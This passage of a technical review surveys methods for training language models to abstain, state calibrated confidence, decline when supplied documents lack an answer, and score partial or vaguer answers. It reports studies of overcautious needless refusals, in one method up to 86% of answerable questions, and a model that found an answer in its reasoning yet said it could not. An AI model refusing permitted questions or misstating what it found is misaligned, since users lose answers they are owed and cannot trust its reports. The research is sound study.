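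Che and colleagues chose conditions under which they expected the error penalty to fail, so their comparison doesn't settle which method is better in general. *Honesty over Accuracy* compared its penalty-trained models with RLCR-style confidence and a threshold. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the models, each trained for one penalty, did better than the threshold when penalties were high. This may be because high thresholds depend on small differences between confidences near 1, where a modest calibration error changes many decisions. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes a threshold as natural when the model has already found an answer and can check it well. It also notes that confidence depends on how much computation the model uses and how it checks its work, as well as on the question.

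A developer who uses one fixed, high penalty and has enough easy training questions to avoid a collapse may therefore do better with a model trained for that penalty. A developer who needs several thresholds, or whose training questions are mostly hard, has more reason to train stated confidence.

### Does stated confidence track correctness?

Kumaran (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

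Some gap would appear even if confidence were an honest estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict the choices of any model that uses it to decide. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer options could explain. In the four models that answered without a reasoning step, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This means part of these models' stated confidence is a readiness to stand by the answer that has little to do with whether it is right.

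This is a strong reason not to put a threshold on an ordinary model's stated confidence, but it is weaker evidence against confidence training, which aims to tie that confidence to correctness. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward a confident or cautious style without tying it to correctness, and calls for objectives that strengthen the link. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA, so training helps, but Damani and colleagues did not test whether it closes the gap between commitment and correctness.

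The probe that Che and colleagues used reads the model's state before the answer exists, so its output can't reflect a mistake in the answer. The probe also outputs a number directly, while a model that writes its confidence has to sample it as text. If the model never writes "40%", the reward can't reinforce it, just as it can't reinforce an abstention that never occurs. Che and colleagues expect this to be harmless because language models usually start out overconfident, but they did not test written confidence. Damani and colleagues trained written confidence but did not test decisions about abstention.

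He et al. train a model to follow an accuracy target in the prompt. They object that stated confidence needs an external decision rule and sometimes a separate calibration step. The rule is a single comparison, and keeping it outside the model lets a developer change it without retraining. Calibration is the larger burden because it requires labelled questions from actual users.

Longer answers need a separate confidence for each claim. If the three museum claims are independent, the full reply has a 0.23 chance of being entirely right, so applying one threshold to the whole reply would withhold the hours and price along with the claim about access.

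### Setting the threshold with an error guarantee

A developer can correct for such errors by choosing the threshold from labelled examples instead of taking the confidence at face value. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) does this without any training. Gemini Pro gives one main answer and ten more with some randomness, then judges how many of the ten match the main one. The system abstains if too few match. The same method of choosing a threshold works with a trained confidence.

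The developer collects n questions with known answers and a maximum error rate, then picks the lowest threshold for which

(number of the n questions answered wrongly + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ maximum error rate

With 100 questions and a 5% limit, the system may answer at most four wrongly. The extra 1 accounts for the next, unseen question. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold can meet the 5% limit, so the system has to abstain on everything.

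In return, the expected share of new questions that the system answers wrongly is at most 5%. This holds for any confidence score, though a worse score leads to more abstentions. The guarantee depends on several conditions.

- The labelled questions and the new ones must be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. If the museum collects its examples in winter and visitors then ask about a summer exhibition, the guarantee no longer applies.
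- The grading must be right. On a dataset with some long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and found that word overlap misjudged between 13 and 45 of them, depending on the measure. A language model's judgement missed 4, and they calculate that the true error rate could then be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.
- The 5% is an average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. For 100 questions, the simplest bound in the paper only ensures with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 16%. For 1,000 questions, that figure is about 9%.

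The 5% is also a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the museum's assistant answers only 20 questions in 100 and gets 5 wrong, it meets the limit even though a quarter of its answers are false. This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit on selective risk, which applies only to answered questions. It also doesn't hold for each kind of question separately, so all 5 wrong answers could be about wheelchair access.

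## When should a model decline if the answer must come from given documents?

A confidence threshold tests only how likely an answer is to be right. When the answer has to come from supplied documents, the model should also decline if the documents don't contain it. The museum's assistant should answer a question about the ticket price, which its passages cover, but decline one about wheelchair access, which they don't.

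Giving the same reward for abstaining on every question can't separate these cases. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses 1, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 makes the assistant less likely to invent an answer about access. But it also raises the chance of being right needed to justify answering the price question from 0.50 to 0.75, so an assistant with a 0.70 chance of reading a complicated price list correctly would now abstain. A developer who knows which training questions the passages answer can avoid this by rewarding abstention only on the rest. Authored-Sentence Credit, which nearly eliminated refusals, has no such reward.

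### Four cells and a hard case

These example rewards depend on whether the passages are sufficient:

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the answer | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | −0.5 |
| Passages lack the answer | −1 | +1 |

The model doesn't see the label, so it has to judge from the passages. Let s be the probability that they contain the answer, and q the chance that the model's answer is right if they do. Answering has the higher expected reward when

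s × (2q − 1 + 0.5) > (1 − s) × 2

With q = 0.9, the model should answer when s is above 0.61.

The deduction for needless declining also encourages guessing. If the passages certainly contain the price, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever q is above 0.25. Without the deduction, the threshold would be 0.5. A developer who would rather the model decline than misread the price should make the deduction smaller.

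A true answer from memory, such as a mention of a ramp that the passages omit, is harder to score. A reward that compares answers with the known truth would give it +1, and the model would learn to answer from memory whenever it expects to be right. The table gives it −1, which discourages similar false answers but also discourages this true one. A developer could instead accept the claim if the model discloses where it comes from: "The museum's pages don't mention access. I believe there is a ramp, but please check." A wheelchair user would then know that there may be a ramp and that they should phone ahead to confirm.

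### How to label sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. This definition needs no reference answer, so software can apply it to live questions. A page with last year's ticket price still counts as sufficient. However, the passages must settle the question. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

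Given this definition and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. It missed 6.5% of the sufficient contexts, compared with 27.4% for an entailment model that checked whether the passages implied the reference answer. Entailment is a narrower test because it fails when the reference answer is wrong or concerns another person with the same name.

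Joren and colleagues also used the human labels to sort the answers of several 2024 models. The table shows what percentages were right, declined and wrong.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

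All four models declined far more often when the context was insufficient than when it was sufficient, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they still answered between 38% and 50% of the questions with insufficient context.

On three larger benchmarks, labelled by a model, the strongest systems correctly answered about 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. They knew many of the answers from training. They could also guess correctly on yes-or-no questions, or use memory to fill a gap between two passages.

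### Declining without retraining

Declining every question with insufficient context would have discarded many correct answers, so Joren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. They withheld answers that the regression predicted were too likely to be wrong. Using both inputs rather than confidence alone raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on HotpotQA by over 10% when the system answered only its safest questions. On MuSiQue, the regression gave the label no weight for Gemma, so adding it brought no gain.

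This method suits a product meant to give true answers from any source. For an assistant that must stay within its documents, a right answer without sufficient context is still an unsupported claim, so declining based only on the sufficient-context label is closer to the intended rule.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind system that could decline to answer based on its evidence. GopherCite searched the web, wrote several candidate answers with a verbatim quote for each, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model, trained on human preferences, scored each candidate using only the question, the answer and the quote. If the best score fell below a threshold, GopherCite replied "I don't know".

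Human raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported on a set of short factual questions, and 67% on a set that asked for explanations. When it declined about 30% of the questions, these figures rose to about 90% and 80% of the answers it still gave. The refusals were not very selective. For every 100 factual questions, it gave about 80 good answers when it answered them all and about 63 when it declined 30, so about 17 of the 30 withheld answers were good. The low score that leads to a refusal shows that the system found no convincing answer and quote, which can happen even when the documents contain both.

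Fine-tuning on refusals has worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from MuSiQue, changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions that had insufficient context. The model's refusals fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Choosing the 400 questions at random gave almost the same result, so the model had not learned to link refusals to missing evidence.

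### Rewards that depend on the label

Reinforcement learning can directly penalise needless refusals and unsupported answers. Sim and colleagues do this with Ground-GRPO, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do it with *GRACE*. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) propose RSRR for models with a few billion parameters. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards the model for correctly stating what is missing.

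The table leaves out rewards for format and style. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the probability that the question is answerable exceeds the value in the last column, which assumes q = 0.9.

| Method | Answerable: right | Wrong | Declined | Unanswerable: answered | Declined | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-GRPO, second stage | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | about 1 | 0.42 |
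| GRACE | over 1 | 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 | below 0.50 |
| RSRR | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.53 |
| Abstain-R1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if explained | 0.14 or 0.34 |

In Abstain-R1, refusing without a correct explanation is the better choice only if the model is at least 86% sure that the question is unanswerable. In RSRR, declining becomes the better choice once the model is more than 47% sure.

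### Learning to answer, then to decline

Ground-GRPO first trains on 300 answerable questions. A statement that contains a reference answer gets a reward of 0.5, plus another 0.5 if its citation supports it, or minus 0.5 if the citation doesn't. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds the rewards for attempting an answer and for declining.

Sim and colleagues measure the result with Trust-Score, which Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. It averages three F1 scores, each between 0 and 100:

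- Grounded refusals: one F1 score for answering the answerable questions and another for declining the rest, averaged.
- Answer correctness: the share of the reference claims found in the passages that the answer also contains. A true claim from memory earns nothing. Precision averages this share over the questions answered, and recall over the answerable ones.
- Grounded citations: whether the cited documents support each statement, and whether each citation is needed.

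A question counts as answerable if the documents imply at least one reference claim, even if they cover only part of what the user asked.

The refusal score depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. In the ELI5 test set, 207 of 1,000 questions are answerable. A model that answers everything scores 17 on grounded refusals, and one that declines everything scores 44. The other two components of the total score prevent the model that declines everything from getting a high total.

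The models here write out their reasoning before they answer. On ExpertQA, whose questions are unlike those used in training, the two stages worked much better together than separately.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: answered | Refusal score | Trust-Score | Qwen3-8B: answered | Refusal score | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 26.6 | 27.7 | 82.6% | 43.7 | 42.2 |
| First stage only | 98.5% | 26.0 | 28.9 | 99.4% | 25.9 | 37.8 |
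| Second stage only | 97.7% | 27.0 | 30.6 | 80.8% | 45.6 | 44.5 |
| Both | 45.5% | 63.8 | 47.1 | 52.7% | 60.9 | 52.6 |

The passages contain answers to about 31% of these questions. This figure follows from the refusal score of a model that answered every question. The models therefore still answered too many questions after both stages.

Surprisingly, Ground-GRPO's first stage helps with refusals, even though Gao and colleagues found that correctness-only training could remove abstention permanently. The stage may be too short to do that. Sim and colleagues suggest that learning everything at once gives a noisier training signal.

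The method failed with the version of Llama-3.1-8B that doesn't reason first. It answered only 1 to 4% of questions at first and all of them by the end. The rewards may explain this. With half the questions answerable and q at 0.9, the average reward per question is 0.70 for answering everything and 0.50 for declining everything. A model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones therefore does better by always answering. Removing the deduction for bad citations also led two Qwen3 models to answer nearly every question.

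A model can also find the answer and still decline. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model settled on Josef Bican, with 805, in its reasoning but replied that it couldn't find an answer. Sim and colleagues added a reward for consistency between the reasoning and the decision. Consistency rose by 8%, but Trust-Score fell by 1.2%.

### Disclosed answers from memory

GRACE allows the model to answer from memory if it first opens a separate block that marks the evidence in the passages as insufficient. Otherwise, the model quotes evidence from the passages before answering. On an answerable question, it receives a reward of 1 for choosing to quote, plus credit for how closely the quote and answer match the references. On an unanswerable question, it receives 1 for marking the evidence as insufficient, and the answer that follows does not affect the reward.

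Training therefore doesn't reward the model for accuracy when it discloses that an answer comes from memory. The wheelchair user would know that a claim about a ramp didn't come from the museum, but not how reliable it was. In the tests, Zhao and colleagues count an undisclosed answer from memory as wrong even if it is true.

To create unanswerable questions, they replace the supporting passages with unhelpful ones. They use five retrieval methods, so these distractors range from random to very close to the topic. The same question can appear with its evidence in one example and without it in another, which makes it harder for the model to learn to refuse based on topic.

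The table gives the percentage of answerable questions that each model answered correctly, then the percentage of unanswerable questions for which it declined or disclosed the gap. QASPER contains questions about research papers.

| Model | QASPER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3 / 74.9 | 91.6 / 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 70.6 / 30.7 | 27.4 / 89.2 |
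| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1 / 74.5 | 88.9 / 44.6 |

On QASPER, both models became much better at recognising missing evidence and lost few correct answers. On HotpotQA, Llama went from declining too often to answering too often. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

Their comparison with other methods shows why a reward needs to cover both rows of the four-cell table. ARENA-8B, whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence, answered 87.8% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly and declined none of the unanswerable ones. Qwen3-4B trained on the preference data of Song, Sim and colleagues declined 96.6% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones correctly.

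### Needless refusals on unfamiliar questions

RSRR trains Llama-3.2-3B on BeerQA, whose questions often require several documents. The model must give the right answer, or output a fixed code if the documents don't contain the answer. The weight on the reward for doing this grows from 3 to 7 during training, so that the model can explore early on.

A further term takes the relevance of the model's written reasoning to the question and subtracts that of the most relevant single document. To score above zero, the model has to combine evidence instead of repeating one document. These are averages over four datasets:

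| Training | Correct refusals | Needless refusals | Right answers, evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 9.9% | 43.1% |
| Without the relevance term | 94.6% | 35.9% | 48.5% |
| Full RSRR | 90.3% | 28.2% | 54.4% |

The relevance term reduced needless refusals, but they were still almost three times as common as before training. Most of the increase was on questions from outside the training data. Needless refusals rose only from 7.5% to 8.8% on BeerQA, which was used for training. They rose from 9.2% to 54.6% on StrategyQA, where the documents often leave steps of the argument unstated, and to 85.6% when irrelevant documents were added.

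Rajapakse and de Rijke regard this caution as an intentional trade-off for high-stakes uses. That is reasonable when an unsupported answer could do harm, but an assistant that refused 86% of answerable questions would be nearly useless. Developers should measure needless refusals on the kinds of questions real users ask.

### Refusals that depend on the prompt

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA*, Wang and colleagues combined their all-or-nothing reward for long answers with a reward for short questions that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. With this combination, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, while its right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%.

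The models learned to refuse before they learned to answer better. In MiMo-7B's training, wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 steps, and accuracy rose noticeably only after that. A developer who stops training early may therefore get most of the increase in refusals without much gain in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the trained model would still refuse without an instruction to do so. During training, half of the prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt.

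The long-document questions came with texts that contained the answers, so the model never needed to refuse. But the accuracy measure for these questions counts a refusal that makes no claims as correct. If the training reward followed the same rule, a refusal would lose at most the 0.2 deduction for thin content.

### What wrong labels teach

Rewards that depend on whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question are unreliable when the sufficiency labels are wrong. GRACE and RSRR make a question unanswerable by replacing the passages that annotators marked as evidence, but a replacement may also contain the answer. An entailment check can also miss an answer that requires an inference.

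Suppose 10% of the answerable questions are mislabelled "unanswerable". On these questions, the example rewards are +1 for declining and −1 for a correct answer. How much this teaches the model to decline needlessly depends on whether it can recognise the mislabelled questions.

If the labeling errors are random, the model should still answer every clearly answerable question. Such a question has a 0.9 chance of being labeled correctly. With q = 0.9, answering earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 on average, and declining earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35. Only borderline cases change, because the break-even value of s rises from 0.61 to 0.67.

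Labelling errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. For example, the labelling model may fail on questions that require arithmetic, such as the price for a family of four. The assistant can learn to recognise these questions, and it will decline all of them if more than 39% have the wrong label.

| Where the 10% of errors fall | Answerable questions the model learns to decline |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all questions | 0% |
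| On every question of a type that makes up 10% | 10% |
| On half of a type that makes up 20% | 20% |
| On a third of a type that makes up 30% | 0% |

In the worst case, a model could learn to decline about 25% of answerable questions, which happens when the errors cover just over 39% of a type. If the labels came from an entailment model that missed 27.4% of sufficient contexts, the worst case would be about 70%. A lower break-even value reduces the worst case. With Abstain-R1's rewards for an unexplained refusal, a 10% error rate could teach a model to decline at most 12% of answerable questions.

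Labelling errors also distort test results. With 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions and the same 10% error rate, a perfect model would correctly answer 50 questions labelled unanswerable. It would decline only 500 of the 550 questions with that label, and so score 91% instead of 100%. Before training, a developer should check a sample of the "unanswerable" labels by hand and look for patterns among the mistakes.

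### Does explaining the gap prevent easy refusals?

Abstain-R1 trains Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics questions, about 30% of which lack information needed to solve them. One example gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A refusal earns a reward of 0.3, and a small verifier model adds 0.7 if the explanation matches a reference. In this example, the reference explanation is that y is undefined. The test set also includes reading comprehension and medical questions.

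| Training | Right answers | Needless refusals | Correct refusals | Correct refusals with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, no reward for explaining | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both, no deduction for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
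| Full Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The deduction for needless refusals did most to stop the model from using refusals as a shortcut. Without it, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions instead of 20.4%. The reward for explaining did not reduce needless refusals, which were slightly less common without it, but it raised the share of correct refusals with the right explanation from 78% to 81%. The model learned to explain refusals mostly from supervised examples, since reinforcement learning alone rarely produced a correct explanation.

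This experiment can't show whether explanations would deter easy refusals when labels are missing, because Liang and colleagues deduct 1 for any refusal of an answerable question, whatever its explanation. Without labels, an explanation could be more useful because it gives a checker a specific claim to test. For example, "The pages give no ticket price" is false if a ticket price appears anywhere in the passages.

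How much the explanation helps depends on the question. If a visitor asks only about wheelchair access, the assistant can say what is missing by repeating the question, without reading the passages. If the visitor asks where the museum's architect was born, a good explanation might be that the pages give the architect's name but not the birthplace, which the assistant could write only if it had found the name.

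The usual support check may reject any statement that information is missing, so rewarding explanations of what is missing requires a different test. The checker should search the passages for the item described as missing and reject the explanation if the item is there. Ground-GRPO currently discourages such explanations because it recognises a refusal by its similarity to one fixed apology. On an unanswerable question, a more informative refusal could fall below the required similarity of 0.85 and receive no reward.

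## How should an answer to part of a question be scored?

A single label for the whole question doesn't help to score a partial answer, because the answer may omit a part or give it less specifically than the user asked. The user learns nothing about an omitted part, but a vaguer answer such as "tickets cost between €10 and €15" may be enough to plan a visit. Omissions and vaguer answers therefore need different scoring rules.

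### Scoring each part separately

For omissions, the simplest rule applies the error penalty to each part of the question. A supported part earns 1, an unsupported part loses λ, and a withheld part earns 0. The three museum claims have chances of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 of passing the checker, which gives these expected scores:

| Reply | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
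| Hours and price | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Hours, price and access | 1.10 | −0.80 | −6.50 |

The two-part reply scores highest with λ = 1 and λ = 3. With λ = 9, the answering threshold is 0.9, so the model should give only the hours.

Under the supported share, adding the price to the hours lowers the expected score, because the price's 0.80 is below the hours' 0.95. Under the sum with λ = 3, adding the price raises the expected score by 0.20, whatever else the reply contains. A developer who wants every question to count equally can divide the sum by the number of parts the visitor asked about. Dividing by the number of parts answered would again lower the score for adding the price, since the hours alone would score 0.80 and the two-part reply 0.50.

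Some graders give no partial credit. *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of difficult science questions, tells its grader to mark a multi-part answer incorrect if any part is wrong, and to reject refusals as invalid. This is reasonable in an exam where every part has an answer. But if the model gave the museum visitor the hours and the price and said it couldn't answer the part about access, it would score nothing under this rule, so it would lose nothing by inventing that answer.

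But partial credit can slow learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that training can stall on mediocre answers that the model already gives often. In the simplest case they analyse, the push towards a reply is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. Suppose the assistant gives only the hours 60% of the time (scoring 1), the hours and price 5% of the time (scoring 2), and neither 35% of the time (scoring 0). The average score is 0.70, so the push towards the hours alone is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, while the push towards the fuller reply is 0.05 × 1.30 = 0.065. If the fuller reply scored 1 and the others 0, the push would be −0.03 for the hours alone and +0.05 for the fuller reply.

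Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, it might learn only the easier one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some of these uneven cases, though, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the two instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. They also cite earlier work that started with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing, which helped when the model almost never got everything right at first.

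In the museum example, an all-or-nothing reward would have to require a reply to answer every part the passages cover and invent no others. Another option is to compute a separate advantage for each part, as Authored-Sentence Credit does for each sentence. A correct price would then be compared only with how the other sampled replies handle the price, which might prevent the model from learning to give only the hours.

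### What a statement of the gap should earn

If withholding earns 0, a reply that silently skips wheelchair access scores the same as one that notes the gap. A developer could add a bonus for each notice, but this also raises the threshold for answering. With λ = 3, a bonus of 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.80, which is the price claim's chance of passing. With any larger bonus, the model would have a higher expected score if it said the price was missing.

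The bonus should therefore go only to notices that a search of the passages confirms, and false notices should lose points. If the bonus and the deduction are both 0.2, the notice about access earns 0.2 and a false notice about the price loses 0.2. Stating the price still earns 0.20 on average.

Some ways of saying that information is missing are more useful than others. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models on questions with missing premises and rewards three responses in order of preference: asking for the missing information, answering conditionally, and abstaining. A visitor who asks for "the ticket price" without giving an age could get a conditional answer, such as "€12 for adults and €6 for children". Asking the visitor doesn't help with wheelchair access, because the gap is in the museum's pages, so the best reply is to say what is missing and where to find out.

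### A pilot that judges each part

In November 2026, Mohammadi ran a small pilot to test how models handle partly covered questions. Its 30 cases pair each of five three-part questions, on UK immigration, international education and software tools, with six versions of a short reference text. The versions cover one, two or all three parts of the question. Some could lead a model to a conclusion that the text doesn't support. For example, one text says that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the entitlement includes. A model might still conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

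A judge model gives each part one of six verdicts. The pilot only counts the verdicts, but the last column shows the score each would get in the part-by-part sum.

| Part | Verdict | Score in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Answered from the text | 1 |
| Covered | Answered, with an unsupported claim added | 1 − λ |
| Covered | Withheld | 0 |
| Not covered | Withheld | 0, plus any bonus for a notice |
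| Not covered | Unsupported claim | −λ |
| Either | Refused on safety or policy grounds | Scored separately |

An added claim counts against the model even if it is true. Mohammadi sampled five responses per case from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, first with only the reference text and then with a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the text and to say so when the text didn't cover part of the question.

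| | Haiku, text only | Haiku, instructed | Llama, text only | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

With the instruction, Llama made roughly ten fewer unsupported claims for every additional covered part it withheld. A developer should try an instruction like this before training a model for the same purpose.

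The errors that remained were mostly overstatements of the text, which are hard for judges to identify. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". In the first check by hand, Mohammadi's labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts, but that was before the verdict for added claims existed. With the new verdict, they matched on only 18 of 30, partly because of Mohammadi's labelling errors. After Mohammadi clarified the rules, they matched on 20 of 30.

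RAGAS, which scores the share of claims that are supported, was less suitable than the part-level judge. On 20 hand-labelled responses, the part-level judge agreed with Mohammadi 19 times on whether a response contained an unsupported claim. RAGAS agreed 15 times if any score below 1 counts as detecting an unsupported claim. It scored all 20 responses below 1, including the five without an unsupported claim, and no other cutoff would have separated the two groups.

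The results also depended on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for the instructed Haiku and from 8% to 19% for the instructed Llama. Without the instruction, the first judge scored Haiku 10 percentage points higher than Llama on the share of parts handled correctly. Sonnet scored Haiku 2 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

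In training, the choice of judge could decide whether a model learns to answer at all. If λ is 3, a covered part with an added claim scores −2. The first judge found such claims in 25% of the covered parts that Haiku answered without the instruction. If the rest were correct, the average score for answering would be 0.25. The second judge found them in 56%, which lowers the average to −0.68, so the model would do better to withhold parts that the text covers.

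The pilot is too small to settle any of this. Mohammadi wrote all 30 cases and the rules, and did all the hand labelling. One of the two models tested was also the default judge, and both judges come from the same family. The first judge scored the instructed Haiku as nearly perfect, so the cases are too easy to distinguish between stronger models.

### Credit for less specific answers

A vague answer can be right when a specific one would be wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, 2024) asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born. It replied March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. The dates were wrong but the year was right, and an ordinary grader would give no credit for the correct year.

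Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions, each with correct answers at several levels of detail. An answer that matches level i scores exp(−k(i − 1)), so the most specific level (i = 1) scores 1, and k sets how quickly the score falls as answers become less specific. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and uses a model to find what they have in common. For the birth date, that would be "1958".

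With PaLM 2-M, DRAG and prompts that let the model say "I don't know" both reduced errors from 50% to between 35% and 37%. The prompts did this by having the model decline up to 20% of the questions, while with DRAG it declined 7%. The model also gave correct but less specific answers to 20% of the questions with DRAG, compared with 5% with the prompts.

As a reward, this scoring would encourage guessing, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, subtract 1 for a wrong answer. They also base the credit for a right answer on how much uncertainty it removes:

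credit = log(uncertainty before ÷ uncertainty left) ÷ log(uncertainty before ÷ smallest possible uncertainty)

Scoring for dates starts from a range of 1,000 years. A correct decade narrows the range to 10 years and earns 0.36, a correct year earns 0.54, and a correct day earns 1.

Suppose a visitor asks when the museum opened, and the passages are confusing. The table shows the expected score for answers at each level of detail under different error penalties.

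| Answer | Chance of being right | Credit if right | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.19 | −0.41 |
| Decade | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Century | 0.995 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

As the penalty grows, the best answer changes from the year to the decade to the century. If the model could only give the exact day or abstain, it should abstain at all three penalties. This rule combines easily with part-by-part scoring, because each supported part can earn credit for its level of detail instead of a fixed 1.

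Ellinger and Groh used this score to evaluate models but not to train them. For their training data on dates and places, they sampled 20 answers to each question and used the most specific value on which at least 16 agreed as the target. If there was no such value, the target was "I don't know". The table gives the average score on questions about dates, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the score when software cuts the untrained model's answers to one level of detail, such as the year, chosen afterwards to maximise the score.

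| Model | Before training | After training | Best single level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

All four models improved, but only Ministral and Qwen clearly beat the simple cut, and Gemma fell far short of it. On questions about other subjects, Gemma's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 36.2%, yet its untrained answers won 46.6% of comparisons and its trained ones only 14.1%. In most of its losses, the trained model replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the fixed agreement level of 16 in 20 may have encouraged too many answers. Agreement also measures only what a model tends to repeat, which may be false.

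### Making claims vaguer or deleting them

In a long answer, some claims are more doubtful than others. *Selective Abstraction*, a method from Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, makes only the doubtful ones vaguer:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
3. For each claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions and states its confidence in each.
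4. The software keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
5. The model combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

With a threshold of 0.85, "tickets cost €12", with a confidence of 0.80, might become "tickets cost between €10 and €15".

To measure how much information the new answer keeps, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

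information = 1 − log(number of matching entities) ÷ log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39, and "born in England" has a value of 0.28. Coverage is the total information in the new answer divided by the total information in the original answer.

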